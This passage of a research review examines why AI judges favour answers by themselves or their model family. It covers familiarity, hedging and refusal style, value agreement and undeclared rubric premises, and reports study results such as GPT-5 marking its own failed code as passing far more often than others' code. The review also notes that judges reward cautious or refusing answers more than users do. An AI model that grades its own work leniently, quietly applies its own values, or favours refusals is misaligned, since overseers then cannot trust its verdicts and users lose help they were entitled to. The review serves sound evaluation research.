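In the main experiment, each judge had compared 200 pairs of stories without this control. The effects were small. When asked which story was better, the raw OLMo-2 model favoured the more predictable one by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, while the Zephyr judges slightly favoured the less predictable one or showed no preference. Assistant training increased the preference for predictable text by less than one point in every judge, though the data are consistent with an increase of about five points on the pairs that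 differed most.

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval models, which search engines use to score how well a document matches a query. Llama 2 rewrote human-written documents at different temperatures, which kept the content nearly the same, and people checked the quality of the results. The retrieval models gave higher scores to the more predictable versions. A further analysis, comparing human-written documents with rewritten ones, estimated that lower perplexity raised the score in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but only 10 of the estimates were statistically significant. That analysis assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, which is doubtful because rewriting also changes the style. Retrieval models are also not chat judges, but rewriting a fixed text seems a better way to vary predictability than asking for a new story.

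*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) reports the nearest test on chat judges. Five judges, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each then compared its own answer with another model's. Replacing two words in a judge's explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer its own wrong answers. In a check of 500 examples, people rated the original and altered versions as equally good. Altering a judge's own text affected the judge more than altering the other model's text.

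Self-recognition also fell, and Mahbub and Feng attribute the result to that. The familiarity hypothesis predicts the same result, since a synonym that the judge would not have used makes its text less predictable. Mahbub and Feng report no perplexity figures, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

In a second experiment, each judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words. The judges then favoured their own wrong answers more. If only familiar wording mattered, self-preference should have fallen, because the rewriting should have made the two answers similarly predictable. Mahbub and Feng think that once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Wording still had some influence, since the three larger judges became more likely to pick the rival's correct choice when the researchers attached the judge's own style of reasoning to it.

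The paraphrasing result does not quite rule out familiarity, because a model can predict an answer's conclusion as well as its wording. A judge that usually puts promises first would probably find Answer B about the father's secret more predictable than an answer that puts the siblings first, even if both had the same style. To equalise perplexity, an evaluator would have to make Answer B's wording stranger, and people might then no longer think the two answers equally well written.

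## Register: hedging, caveats, refusals and tone

Register is the manner of an answer: how much it hedges, how many caveats it adds, how evenly it treats the two sides, how warm it sounds and how it arranges its points. Two answers can give nearly the same advice in very different registers. Answer B about the father's secret tells the woman to keep her promise. Another model might write, "I'd lean towards keeping your promise, though you know your family best, and you could ask him again," which hedges and defers to her.

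Under the register hypothesis, judges prefer answers from their own family because of the answers' style. The hypothesis combines three claims: models from one developer phrase moral advice differently from other developers' models, judges reward their own family's style, and they do this more when they cannot check an answer's content.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. In the example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the balanced Answer A and GPT-5 the firm Answer B. If GPT-5 is just as balanced on most moral questions, the two families don't differ in manner. If Claude Haiku 4.5 likes balanced answers but GPT and Qwen judges like them equally, Answer A benefits under every judge and Haiku shows no family preference. If Haiku gives balanced answers the same bonus on a question about tax rates, it does favour its family's manner, but the effect is no larger for moral advice.

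### When a taste becomes family preference

A little algebra shows what the hypothesis needs. Suppose judge j adds t_j points for each caveat in an answer (t_j is negative if it deducts points), and answers from family c contain m_c caveats on average. If all the answers are equally good, the judge's credit for that family's manner is t_j × m_c. After subtracting the judge's general generosity and the credit that all judges give the family, what remains is

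(t_j − t̄) × (m_c − m̄)

where the bars mark averages over the panel. For a judge grading its own family, this is zero if all judges have the same taste, and also if all families write the same number of caveats.

A judge can show family preference while penalizing its own family's style, as long as it penalizes that style less than other judges do. Suppose family H writes three caveats per answer and family P writes one. The H judge deducts 0.2 points per caveat and the P judge deducts 0.6. The H judge then scores H's answer 0.4 points below P's, and the P judge scores it 1.2 points below. Relative to P's answer, H's answer does 0.8 points better under the H judge than under the P judge, and the panel method of Awuni and colleagues would record this as family preference.

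### How far families differ in manner

The evidence that families differ is mostly indirect. Davidson and colleagues found family resemblances using "security questions", and Nik Khah and Bahreini found them in short stories, but neither finding comes from moral advice. Two models from one developer can also differ. For example, GPT-4 opened its list of blue items with a caveat, but GPT-3.5 did not.

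A direct test would be to put the same moral questions to several models from each developer and count the caveats, refusals and firm recommendations. The hypothesis can hold only if models from one developer resemble each other in these counts more than they resemble other developers' models.

Awuni and colleagues included a general measure of style similarity in their four-family panel, and it did not predict the judges' verdicts. This counts against a broad version of the hypothesis, in which judges favor any resemblance in writing. It is little evidence for or against the narrower version, because the measure does not capture hedging. Two answers can use similar vocabulary and layout while one recommends a course of action and the other only sets out the options.

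### Rewriting both answers in one style

If judges favor answers in their own style, giving both answers the same style should reduce self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on the general requests in AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair, in either an "attractive" or a humorous style, and the judges compared them again. The table shows four of their DBG scores (a judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's), in percentage points.

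| Judge | Rival | New style | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (raw) | Llama-3.1-8B (raw) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (raw) | Llama-3.1-70B (raw) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Changing the panel shifts the two scores in a pair by equal and opposite amounts, so it does not affect their sum, which measures how far the two judges disagree about who won. Rewriting reduced this disagreement from 22.0 to 8.6 points for the Llama pair (about 60%) and from 10.4 to 7.1 points for the Qwen pair (about 30%). Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

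Style may not have caused the whole reduction. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than the raw Llama-3.1-8B, and its rewriting may have improved the weaker answers more. That would make a judge that guesses appear less biased, because the win rate its own answers deserve would be closer to 50%. To check that the meaning had survived, the researchers compared numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting. The two sets largely overlapped, but this check could easily miss a dropped caveat.

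Both models in each of these pairs also come from the same developer, so the experiment concerns one model's manner, not a family's. Another experiment in the same paper compares models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After the researchers trained both on the same example conversations, UltraChat-200k, Llama's score against Qwen fell from 10.5 to 2.1, and Qwen's against Llama fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The versions that the developers had themselves trained as assistants scored 6.1 and 7.6 respectively. The drop in scores after shared training fits the idea that judges favour a manner they learned in training. But the shared examples also taught both models what to say and possibly how to judge, so the drop could have other causes.

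### Judges that mark down uncertainty

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) isolates hedging with a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" into finished answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. The phrases changed how confident an answer sounded but not whether it was correct.

In one task, the judge saw a factual question, the reference answer and a respondent's answer, and decided whether the respondent's answer was correct. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The first two columns of figures cover only GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

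| Judge | Factual answer, plain | Factual answer, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

Almost every judge marked hedged answers down, though GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of them on the factual questions. Expressions of certainty, such as "very confidently", also counted against answers, but less than hedging did, so most of the judges seemed to prefer plain statements.

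The penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons when neither model hedged. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Hedging hardly changed how accurately people marked answers. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 factual answers with 87.3% accuracy on the plain version and 87.0% on the hedged one.

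These results don't refute the register hypothesis, although they seem to contradict the idea that judges reward careful, caveated answers. GPT-4o had added the hedges to other models' text, so they were not in any judge's own manner. Hedging a fact is also different from hedging moral advice. "I'm not sure, but 53 is the first prime number above 50" expresses doubt about something the speaker could have checked, whereas a hedge on moral advice, such as "You know your family best", may simply be true. Some of the inserted phrases went further than mild doubt. One answer began, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader could reasonably count as not answering.

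The penalty for hedging doesn't seem to depend on the judge's developer either. On the factual questions, hedging lowered the two Llama judges' results by 47.2 and 3.0 points and GPT-4o's by 19.0, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 2.0. The researchers found that more capable judges were less sensitive to hedging. A penalty that depends on a judge's size would hurt any family that hedges, but it would make a judge favour its own family only if that family hedged less than other models.

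Register can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge can check the content, though it may matter more when the judge cannot. In the factual task, the judges were given the reference answer, and Llama 3 8B still rejected about half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge.

### What 21 judges notice and what they reward

A judge might favour an answer because it notices something in the text that other judges miss, or because it gives more weight to something they all notice. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by having 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and then on each of 87 attributes, including hedging, warmth, directness and tendency to refuse. The judges came from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Muse and Kimi families and included no GPT or Claude models.

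Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This average excludes two small judges with severe position bias and counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Without that second restriction, agreement on attributes was no higher than agreement on winners.

Differences in how judges weight attributes therefore matter too. Cao and colleagues estimated how strongly each attribute predicted a judge's overall choice, and scaled the weights so that an average attribute had a weight of 1. Averaged over the judges, the size of the weight was 1.69 for tendency to refuse, 1.62 for empathy, 1.41 for warmth, 0.81 for directness and 0.57 for hedging. Hedging seems to affect these newer judges' choices less than the EMBER results would suggest. However, the attributes also included close relatives of hedging, such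 as "uncertainty expression" and "qualification", which may have absorbed some of its weight.

Some of the judges' priorities seem to be shared within model families. The researchers list the three attributes with the largest positive weights for each of 19 judges. Calibration, roughly how well an answer's confidence fits what it can support, is on the lists of all six Qwen judges but only three of the other 13. The register hypothesis depends on shared preferences of this kind. But the pattern emerged from a search through 87 attributes, so it could be due to chance, and five of the six Qwen judges belong to the same generation, Qwen 3.5. A shared preference for calibration would also produce family preference only if Qwen answers were better calibrated than others, which the study did not measure.

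The Gemma judges, by contrast, weight criteria differently from each other. Gemma 3 27B gives empathy more weight than the correctness of the final answer, while Gemma 4 31B gives most weight to following instructions. If a developer's models change their preferences this much between versions, a newer judge may not favour responses from older models in its family.

### A warm email and a direct one

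Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 23 selected pairs, and in one pair the people and the model judges preferred different tones. A user wanted to tell a partner company that the user's side would write the first draft of a contract. Yi 1.5 34B wrote a long, courteous email, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short, direct one. All seven people and all 18 model judges with a consistent view found the Yi email warmer. The model judges preferred it by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the Gemini email by 4 to 3.

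One vote would have reversed the human result. The Yi email was also longer and more detailed, so warmth may not have decided the judges' choice. In larger samples, judges and people usually seem to agree about warmth. Across the full collection, where most of the reference verdicts came from people, the warmer answer was preferred about 66% of the time, the more direct answer about 60%, and the more hedged answer 54%.

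The vote on the emails cannot reflect family preference for Yi, because no Yi model was among the judges. It looks more like a preference, shared by many judges, for warm, full replies, which would help any family whose models write that way.

### Caution and refusals

In several of the other selected pairs, one answer was cautious or declined the request and the other complied. The table shows four of these pairs.

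| Request | Cautious answer | Other answer | Judges (cautious–other) | People (cautious–other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best home workout | It depends; see a doctor and a trainer | A list of exercises | 10–11 | 1–6 |
| Care after a tooth extraction | Ask a doctor or nurse | Floss and keep the mouth from drying out | 13–8 | 2–4 |
| A greeting to Obi-Wan Kenobi | Explains that it is an AI | Plays the Jedi | 12–9 | 0–6 |
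| A reminder in 30 minutes | Cannot keep time, but can help set an alarm | Promises to remind the user | 10–11 | 3–4 |

In every row, a larger share of judges than of people preferred the cautious answer. The researchers chose these pairs because the judges disagreed about them, so we cannot tell from them how common the gap is. The people's preferences were not always better. For example, a chatbot that cannot keep time should not promise a reminder, and flossing after an extraction is doubtful advice.

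Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found a similar gap with many more users by comparing Chatbot Arena votes with the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The judges rated ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request might cause harm, more favourably than users did. They did not favour technical refusals in this way, such as a model explaining that it has no live data, so they seem to reward the moral reason for refusing and not just the refusal.

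For the father's secret, such a judge might be lenient towards a model that declines to say whether the woman should break a confidence, even though she asked for help deciding. That would not be family preference, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B come from different developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 would favour its own family in this way only if it were more lenient towards refusals than other judges and Claude models refused more often than other models.

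## Favouring an answer's source or agreeing with its values

Recognition, familiarity and register all concern how an answer reads. A judge may also favour an answer for what it recommends. If a judge puts promises above openness, then when it grades advice about the father's secret, it will give higher marks to answers that tell the woman to keep her promise, whoever wrote them. Its own answers usually give that advice because they come from a model with the same priorities, so they will score higher on average even if the judge doesn't recognise them or favour their wording or manner.

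A reader's comment under the forum post in which Panickssery and colleagues summarised their work describes how a model comes to favour its own answers. To grade an answer to a subjective question, an evaluator in effect answers the question itself and checks whether the two answers match. Two copies of one model match more often than two different models do, so the copy gets better marks. The commenter adds that people would behave the same way. For example, a teacher who marked her own unsigned essay from ten years ago would probably agree with much of it.

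### Splitting a gap of 1.3 points

Suppose the judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and the evaluator groups them by author and by whether they rank promises above openness, as the judge does.

| | Agrees with the judge's ranking | Disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | 8 | 6 |
| Other models' answers | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Agreeing with the judge is worth 2 points in both rows, and being the judge's own work is worth 0.5 in both columns. If 90% of the judge's own answers agree with its ranking and 50% of the others do, the averages are

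0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8 for its own answers

0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 6.5 for the others

Of the 1.3-point gap, 0.5 comes from the judge favouring its own authorship. The other 0.8 arises because the judge's own answers agree with its values 40 percentage points more often, and agreement adds 2 points to a score (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). An evaluator who saw only the averages might report a self-preference of 1.3 points, although 0.8 of that would remain if the judge gave no credit for authorship.

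Agreement with an answer's values can also produce family preference. Suppose 80% of the answers from another model in the judge's family put the promise first, and the judge scores them as it would score the same answers from an unrelated model. Their average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 7.1, which is 0.6 above the unrelated models' average.

The gap is harder to split between authorship and agreement when the judge gives extra credit only to its own answers that it agrees with. If its own answers that it disagrees with score 5.5 instead of 6, the gap is 1.25. The half-point for authorship then applies to 90% of the judge's answers, so it contributes 0.45 to the gap. On a typical rival's answers, only half of which agree with the judge, the same half-point would be worth 0.25. Both figures are legitimate, so researchers have to state which one they report.

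To fill in the table, the evaluator must first find out the judge's ranking, and asking the judge directly may not give a stable answer. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) put 1,730 ethical dilemmas to 20 models in four different wordings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, chose the same action under all four wordings in 82.7% of the dilemmas. In the other 17.3%, it had no settled ranking for an answer to agree with. Another difficulty is that only ten answers in every hundred fall in the cell for the judge's own disagreeing answers. The evaluator can add more by telling the model to argue the opposite case, but the model may argue that case less well.

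### Evidence on the two parts

In the experiment with story ingredients, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also reports a test with 90 research proposals by the same ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 first rewrote the proposals in one style. The label "own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. A label cannot change how far a judge agrees with the content, so what a judge believes about the source has some influence. Neither test shows how judges treat their own answers when nobody tells them the source, because the researchers compared items that the judge had already scored almost equally without labels.

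The unlabelled round is more informative about agreement. A model's selection of ingredients presumably reflects its taste in stories, so a judge should like its own selections if it judges by the same taste. But Grok 4.3 and the smaller of the two Qwen judges scored their own selections 0.67 and 0.90 points lower than the others. A model's choices as an author do not always match its standards as a judge, so an evaluator cannot assume the 90% in the example.

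*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical answers, found that self-preference shrank slightly when the researchers revealed the models' names, which would be surprising if the judges were rewarding the source. Judges also ranked answers from their own family more favourably than outside judges did, and this gap was about as large as the one for their own model's answers alone. The researchers describe this as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition. Either agreement with the medical content or a liking for familiar wording could explain that affinity.

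The evidence that judges favour agreement is more direct on questions with right and wrong answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores for other models and their similarity to the judge, using a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected between two accurate models. A relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy, even for the best judges, and similarity had a larger effect on judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The same may not hold for shared moral priorities, and none of these studies covers all four cells of the table for ethical advice.

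### Applying a standard or hiding one

Whether the 0.8 points for agreement count as bias is debatable. One view is that they don't, because nobody can grade without a standard. If the judge gave a stranger's promise-keeping answer the same mark as its own, it would be treating authors impartially, and a human ethicist who valued promises highly would mark the same way. Removing the 0.8 points would mean giving equal marks to every well-written position, but some deserve less, such as advice to announce the father's diagnosis at a family dinner.

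The opposing view is that the evaluator asked which answer was better, but the judge in effect reported which one puts promises first. A reader of the resulting leaderboard sees that one model gives "better ethical advice" and cannot tell that its lead comes from a contested ranking of values. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks of using models to settle ambiguous cases, calls this "normative smuggling", in which the model enforces its own value commitments while the verdict appears to follow from the rubric. One of its examples of judging by rubric is OpenAI's framework for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, in which a judge looks for faults such as one-sided coverage. If the rubric doesn't define what counts as one-sided, the judge has to decide.

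The undeclared standard also tends to consistently help the model family whose answers share the judge's priorities. If a developer trains a new model on the verdicts, that model may learn to put promises first without anyone choosing this.

The second view seems right when the instructions don't address the conflict, and the first seems right when they settle it. If the evaluator had written "a promise outweighs openness unless someone is in danger", the 0.8 points would be correct grading and only the 0.5 would be bias. The judge's marks could be identical with or without that instruction. Either way, the full 1.3 points affect the ranking for someone choosing a model from the leaderboard.

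### When the rubric leaves the winner open

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, make the complaint about undeclared standards testable. They define silent value completion as a judge naming a winner that the rubric does not determine, without declaring the extra premise needed to reach that verdict. The term describes only the verdict, not what the judge was thinking.

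To see when a rubric determines a winner, let x_k be +1 if the first answer does better on criterion k, −1 if it does worse and 0 if the two are equal. Let w_k be the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. The first answer's lead is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The rubric supports a winner only if this sum has the same sign under every set of weights the rubric allows. Suppose a rubric for the father's secret has two criteria, "respects the father's wish" and "respects the siblings' interest". Answer B meets only the first, and an Answer C that tells the woman to inform her siblings meets only the second. Answer B's lead over C is w₁ − w₂, whose sign depends on which criterion weighs more, so a rubric that gives no weights supports neither answer.

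Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench benchmark to test whether judges respect this limit. Its questions are simple, such as sums, unit conversions and which of two numbers is larger. A program writes the answers so that each one verifiably passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs, one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. The answers were level on all five criteria in 289 pairs, and each was ahead on at least one in the other 1,345.

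In the main test, the judges received a list showing which answer did better on each criterion, so they did not have to read the answers. A rule required them to reply "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, meaning that each answer was ahead on at least one. The rule banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight judges, running without extended reasoning, handled every pair without a conflict correctly. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named winners. Mistral-Small-24B did so 8.9% of the time, GLM-4-9B 81.1%, and the other four between 10% and 26%. Some of these choices changed with the order of the answers. In the 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one ahead on more criteria, which is the majority vote that the rule had banned.

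Reasoning nearly removed this failure. Three open-weight judges with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 conflict judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a newer OpenAI model, read the answers themselves and named no winner in 400 conflict judgments when the prompt stated the rule. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it did not state the premise it had used. Pan and colleagues changed the output format along with the instruction, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

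The judge stated its premise more often on ordinary open-ended requests, which are closer to advice about a family secret. On these requests, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 cases where it had reported a conflict between criteria, and it stated its premise in 29 of them.

A program wrote the answers in TradeoffBench, so no judge graded its own work or that of another model in its family, and the results cannot show that judges fill gaps in their own family's favour. The premise the judges filled in was a count of criteria and had nothing to do with promises or loyalty. But counting can also favour one side. If a rubric has three criteria about considering everyone's interests and one about giving a clear recommendation, the balanced Answer A beats the firm Answer B by three to one, which benefits any family that usually writes balanced answers.

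Judges can also score answers in a way that removes a conflict before they apply the rule. On 23 pairs of open-ended answers where four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, although the prompt told it not to choose in such cases. Each verdict followed from the model's own scores on the criteria, which differed from the raters'. Similarly, a judge that values promises might decide that Answer B also respects the siblings' interest. Its scores would then show no conflict, and Answer B would win under the rule.

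### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

Pan and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers so that they could tell when a judge had gone beyond the rubric. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the No-Consensus Benchmark, about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two defensible answers. The benchmark includes 143 moral dilemmas, some from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with questions about social norms, politics, taste and unsolved science.

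Five models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o) served as both respondents and judges. As respondents, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they saw two arguments of up to 100 words, one for each side, and could pick one or declare a tie. Another copy of the judge's model had written both arguments. In a separate test, the judges scored each argument alone from 0 to 10.

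The models were often neutral as respondents but much less so when they compared pairs as judges, and this held for every model and dataset. When they scored arguments one at a time, the results for moral dilemmas varied between models. Judges that rated both sides as well argued often gave them equal scores. The judges' explanations for moral dilemmas often relied on utilitarian reasoning, such as favouring the option that saves more lives.

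Because one model wrote both sides, authorship cannot explain why its copy preferred one of them, which makes the design useful for studying agreement separately from authorship. The preference may still have other causes, such as the model arguing one side better than the other. Neutrality is measured by the share of ties, so a judge that always picks the first argument would also count as taking sides. Radharapu and colleagues switched the order in half of the cases, which stops position bias from favouring one stance overall but doesn't turn those verdicts into ties. The respondents' neutrality also depended on the prompt, and GPT-4o usually picked a side when it had no explicit neutral option.

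They also had models debate each question over three rounds before a judge decided. The judges declared ties about equally often whichever models were debating, and the researchers concluded that a judge keeps its initial stance regardless of who argues. They consider this compatible with earlier findings of self-preference, but if their conclusion is right, it suggests that judges do not favour their own text, because a judge that did should have reacted when a different model supplied the arguments. However, a steady share of ties is weak evidence of a steady stance, since a judge could change sides on many questions and still declare the same number of ties.

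These results complicate the two-by-two example. A model might call the father's secret debatable when the woman asks, but choose the answer that favours the promise when it judges two firm answers. It might then prefer Answer B to its own balanced Answer A. To apply the example to real models, an evaluator would need to measure how often a judge's verdicts match its own answers.

### Substitutes for a missing answer key

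Every correction for self-preference needs a reference judgment, and for answers to ethical questions, the choice of reference also determines whether agreement with an answer's values counts as merit. Suppose three groups of people grade the answers from the two-by-two example. Each person gives 2 extra points to answers that share their ranking, and none for authorship.

| Reference group | Gap the group sees between the judge's own answers and the others | Self-preference left after subtracting it from 1.3 |
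|---|---|---|
| Puts the promise first | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Evenly split | 0 | 1.3 |
| Puts the siblings first | −0.8 | 2.1 |

The estimate more than quadruples from the first row to the last, even though the judge and the answers are the same in every row. If the questions were arithmetic, the evaluator could say which group was wrong, but here the evaluator would have to settle the dilemma first.

The stand-in test of Roytburg and colleagues has the same problem, because it starts from answers that lost. If the panel puts the siblings first, every answer that favours the promise loses, and the judge's votes for those answers look like mistakes. The researchers warn against treating model-made labels on subjective tasks as a gold standard and recommend human labels.

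Using human labels assumes that the people consulted can speak for those who were not. Pan and colleagues tested a similar assumption on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people rated each pair of answers. They predicted that a rater would prefer whichever answer scored higher on at least one of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and lower on none. The prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when they used the rater's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) when they used the average of the other three raters' scores. Scores from a single other rater did about as badly, so averaging was not the cause. People may well disagree more than this about how much a promise should count.

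Taking a majority assumes that the larger side is right, which was also the problem with the Thai bar exam. For the No-Consensus Benchmark, where human votes were available, Radharapu and colleagues mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. They compared the spread of a judge's verdicts with the spread of human answers, rather than using a majority verdict, and found that more decisive judges matched people less well. This result is partly built in, because they had selected questions that divide people. The comparison also assumes that a judge should reproduce the split, which is reasonable for a survey but odd for advice to one woman.

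The values of models from several developers balance out on a panel only if they differ enough. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan and colleagues found strong shared preferences. They left out the nine least consistent of their 20 models and counted only dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer under all four wordings. On average, the remaining models chose truth over loyalty 93.5% of the time, long-term over short-term interests 83.7%, the community over the individual 72.4% and mercy over justice 68.5%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, so the exact figures may not apply to newer judges. In one dilemma, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must decide whether to keep his secret. A panel with these preferences could vote unanimously against keeping it because its members rank the values the same way.

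Comparing judges with one another, as Awuni and colleagues do, requires no true score. But as with tastes in style, the method treats a value that all the judges share as quality, and it can record a difference in values as family preference. Suppose family H puts the promise first in 90% of its answers and family P in 50%, and neither judge gives credit for authorship. If the H judge adds 2 points for putting the promise first and the P judge adds 2 points for putting the siblings first, H's answers average 0.8 points more than P's under the H judge and 0.8 points less under the P judge. The comparison records a family preference of 1.6 points, all of it due to the judges' agreement with the answers' values.

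Adding human scores to such a comparison may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests for family preference among judges of answers by Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3 and Sarvam-M. It takes each judge's deviation from its average on a question, subtracts the human rater's deviation, and then subtracts the average effect for judges from other families. None of the three families showed a preference distinguishable from zero. If the method subtracts the same human deviation from every judge's, that deviation cancels out in the last step, as the human verdicts did in the four-family panel, and the method still can't detect values that all the judges share.

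An evaluator who only wants to measure the 0.5 points for authorship doesn't have to decide whether the promise or the siblings should come first. They can compare the judge's own answers that put the promise first with other models' answers that do the same, and likewise for answers that put the siblings first. Roytburg and colleagues did something similar when they restricted their stand-ins to answers with the same mistake as the judge's. For ethical advice, somebody still has to sort the answers by what they recommend, which is difficult with one like Answer A that recommends nothing, and check that the matched answers are equally well argued.

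## Subjective criteria compared with checkable ones

A judge might favour its own answers more when a criterion is a matter of opinion, because no program or answer key can contradict the judge. Advice about the father's secret would then be close to the worst case. At first, Chen, Wang and colleagues studied open-ended requests while another team studied math and code with a different measure, so their results could not be compared directly.

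In April 2026, Pombal and colleagues applied the same measure to instruction-following, code and medical chat. They tested 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude families, and each model both answered the questions and judged the answers. For instruction-following they used IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain demands such as "no commas". For code they used LiveCodeBench, where a program must pass hidden tests. They kept 177 problems newer than 4 January 2025, which the models were less likely to have trained on, and counted each of the 5,685 tests as one criterion. A program can check the criteria in both of these benchmarks, while those in HealthBench, the medical benchmark, range from factual accuracy to tone.

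### A ratio of two error rates

The measure is the ratio from their perplexity test, which counts only criteria that an answer failed:

(share of its own failures that the judge marks as met) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as met)

GPT-5's code failed 337 hidden tests. As a judge, GPT-5 marked 128 of those failures (38.0%) as passes, compared with an average of 1.88% of unrelated models' failures. The ratio of the two rates is 20.15 before rounding. The wrong-answer test by Chen, Wei and colleagues used only the first rate, so a judge that accepts every model's mistakes did badly on it, whereas here such a judge gets a ratio of 1.

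The denominator excludes other models from the judge's family, since family preference would otherwise raise the baseline. To measure family preference, the researchers replace the judge's own failures in the numerator with those of its relatives.

| Judge | Instruction-following | Code | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
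| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

Self-preference was lowest on medical chat, the benchmark with subjective criteria. The median ratio there was 1.02, with six of the 12 judges above 1 and five below. On instruction-following, the median was 1.07 and 11 judges were above 1, but the researchers count only two of these as statistically significant. Code had the largest ratios, with a median of 1.44 and ten judges above 1.

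The family ratios look similar. GPT-5's ratio for its relative GPT-oss-120B was 11.91 on code and 1.37 on medical chat. Both Llama judges and both Claude judges had ratios below 1 for their relatives on medical chat. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's code (8.95) than towards its own.

### What a small denominator does

The size of a ratio depends heavily on how many mistakes the judge makes about responses from unrelated models, so a ratio of 20 is not necessarily much worse than a ratio of 1.3. The table shows the rates behind some of the ratios.

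| Judge and benchmark | Own failures marked as met | Unrelated models' failures marked as met | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B, code | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, code | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5, instructions | 21.9% | 14.9% | 7.0 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instructions | 98.6% | 95.8% | 2.8 | 1.03 |
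| GPT-5, medical chat | 8.3% | 5.4% | 2.9 | 1.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B, medical chat | 56.1% | 48.4% | 7.7 | 1.16 |

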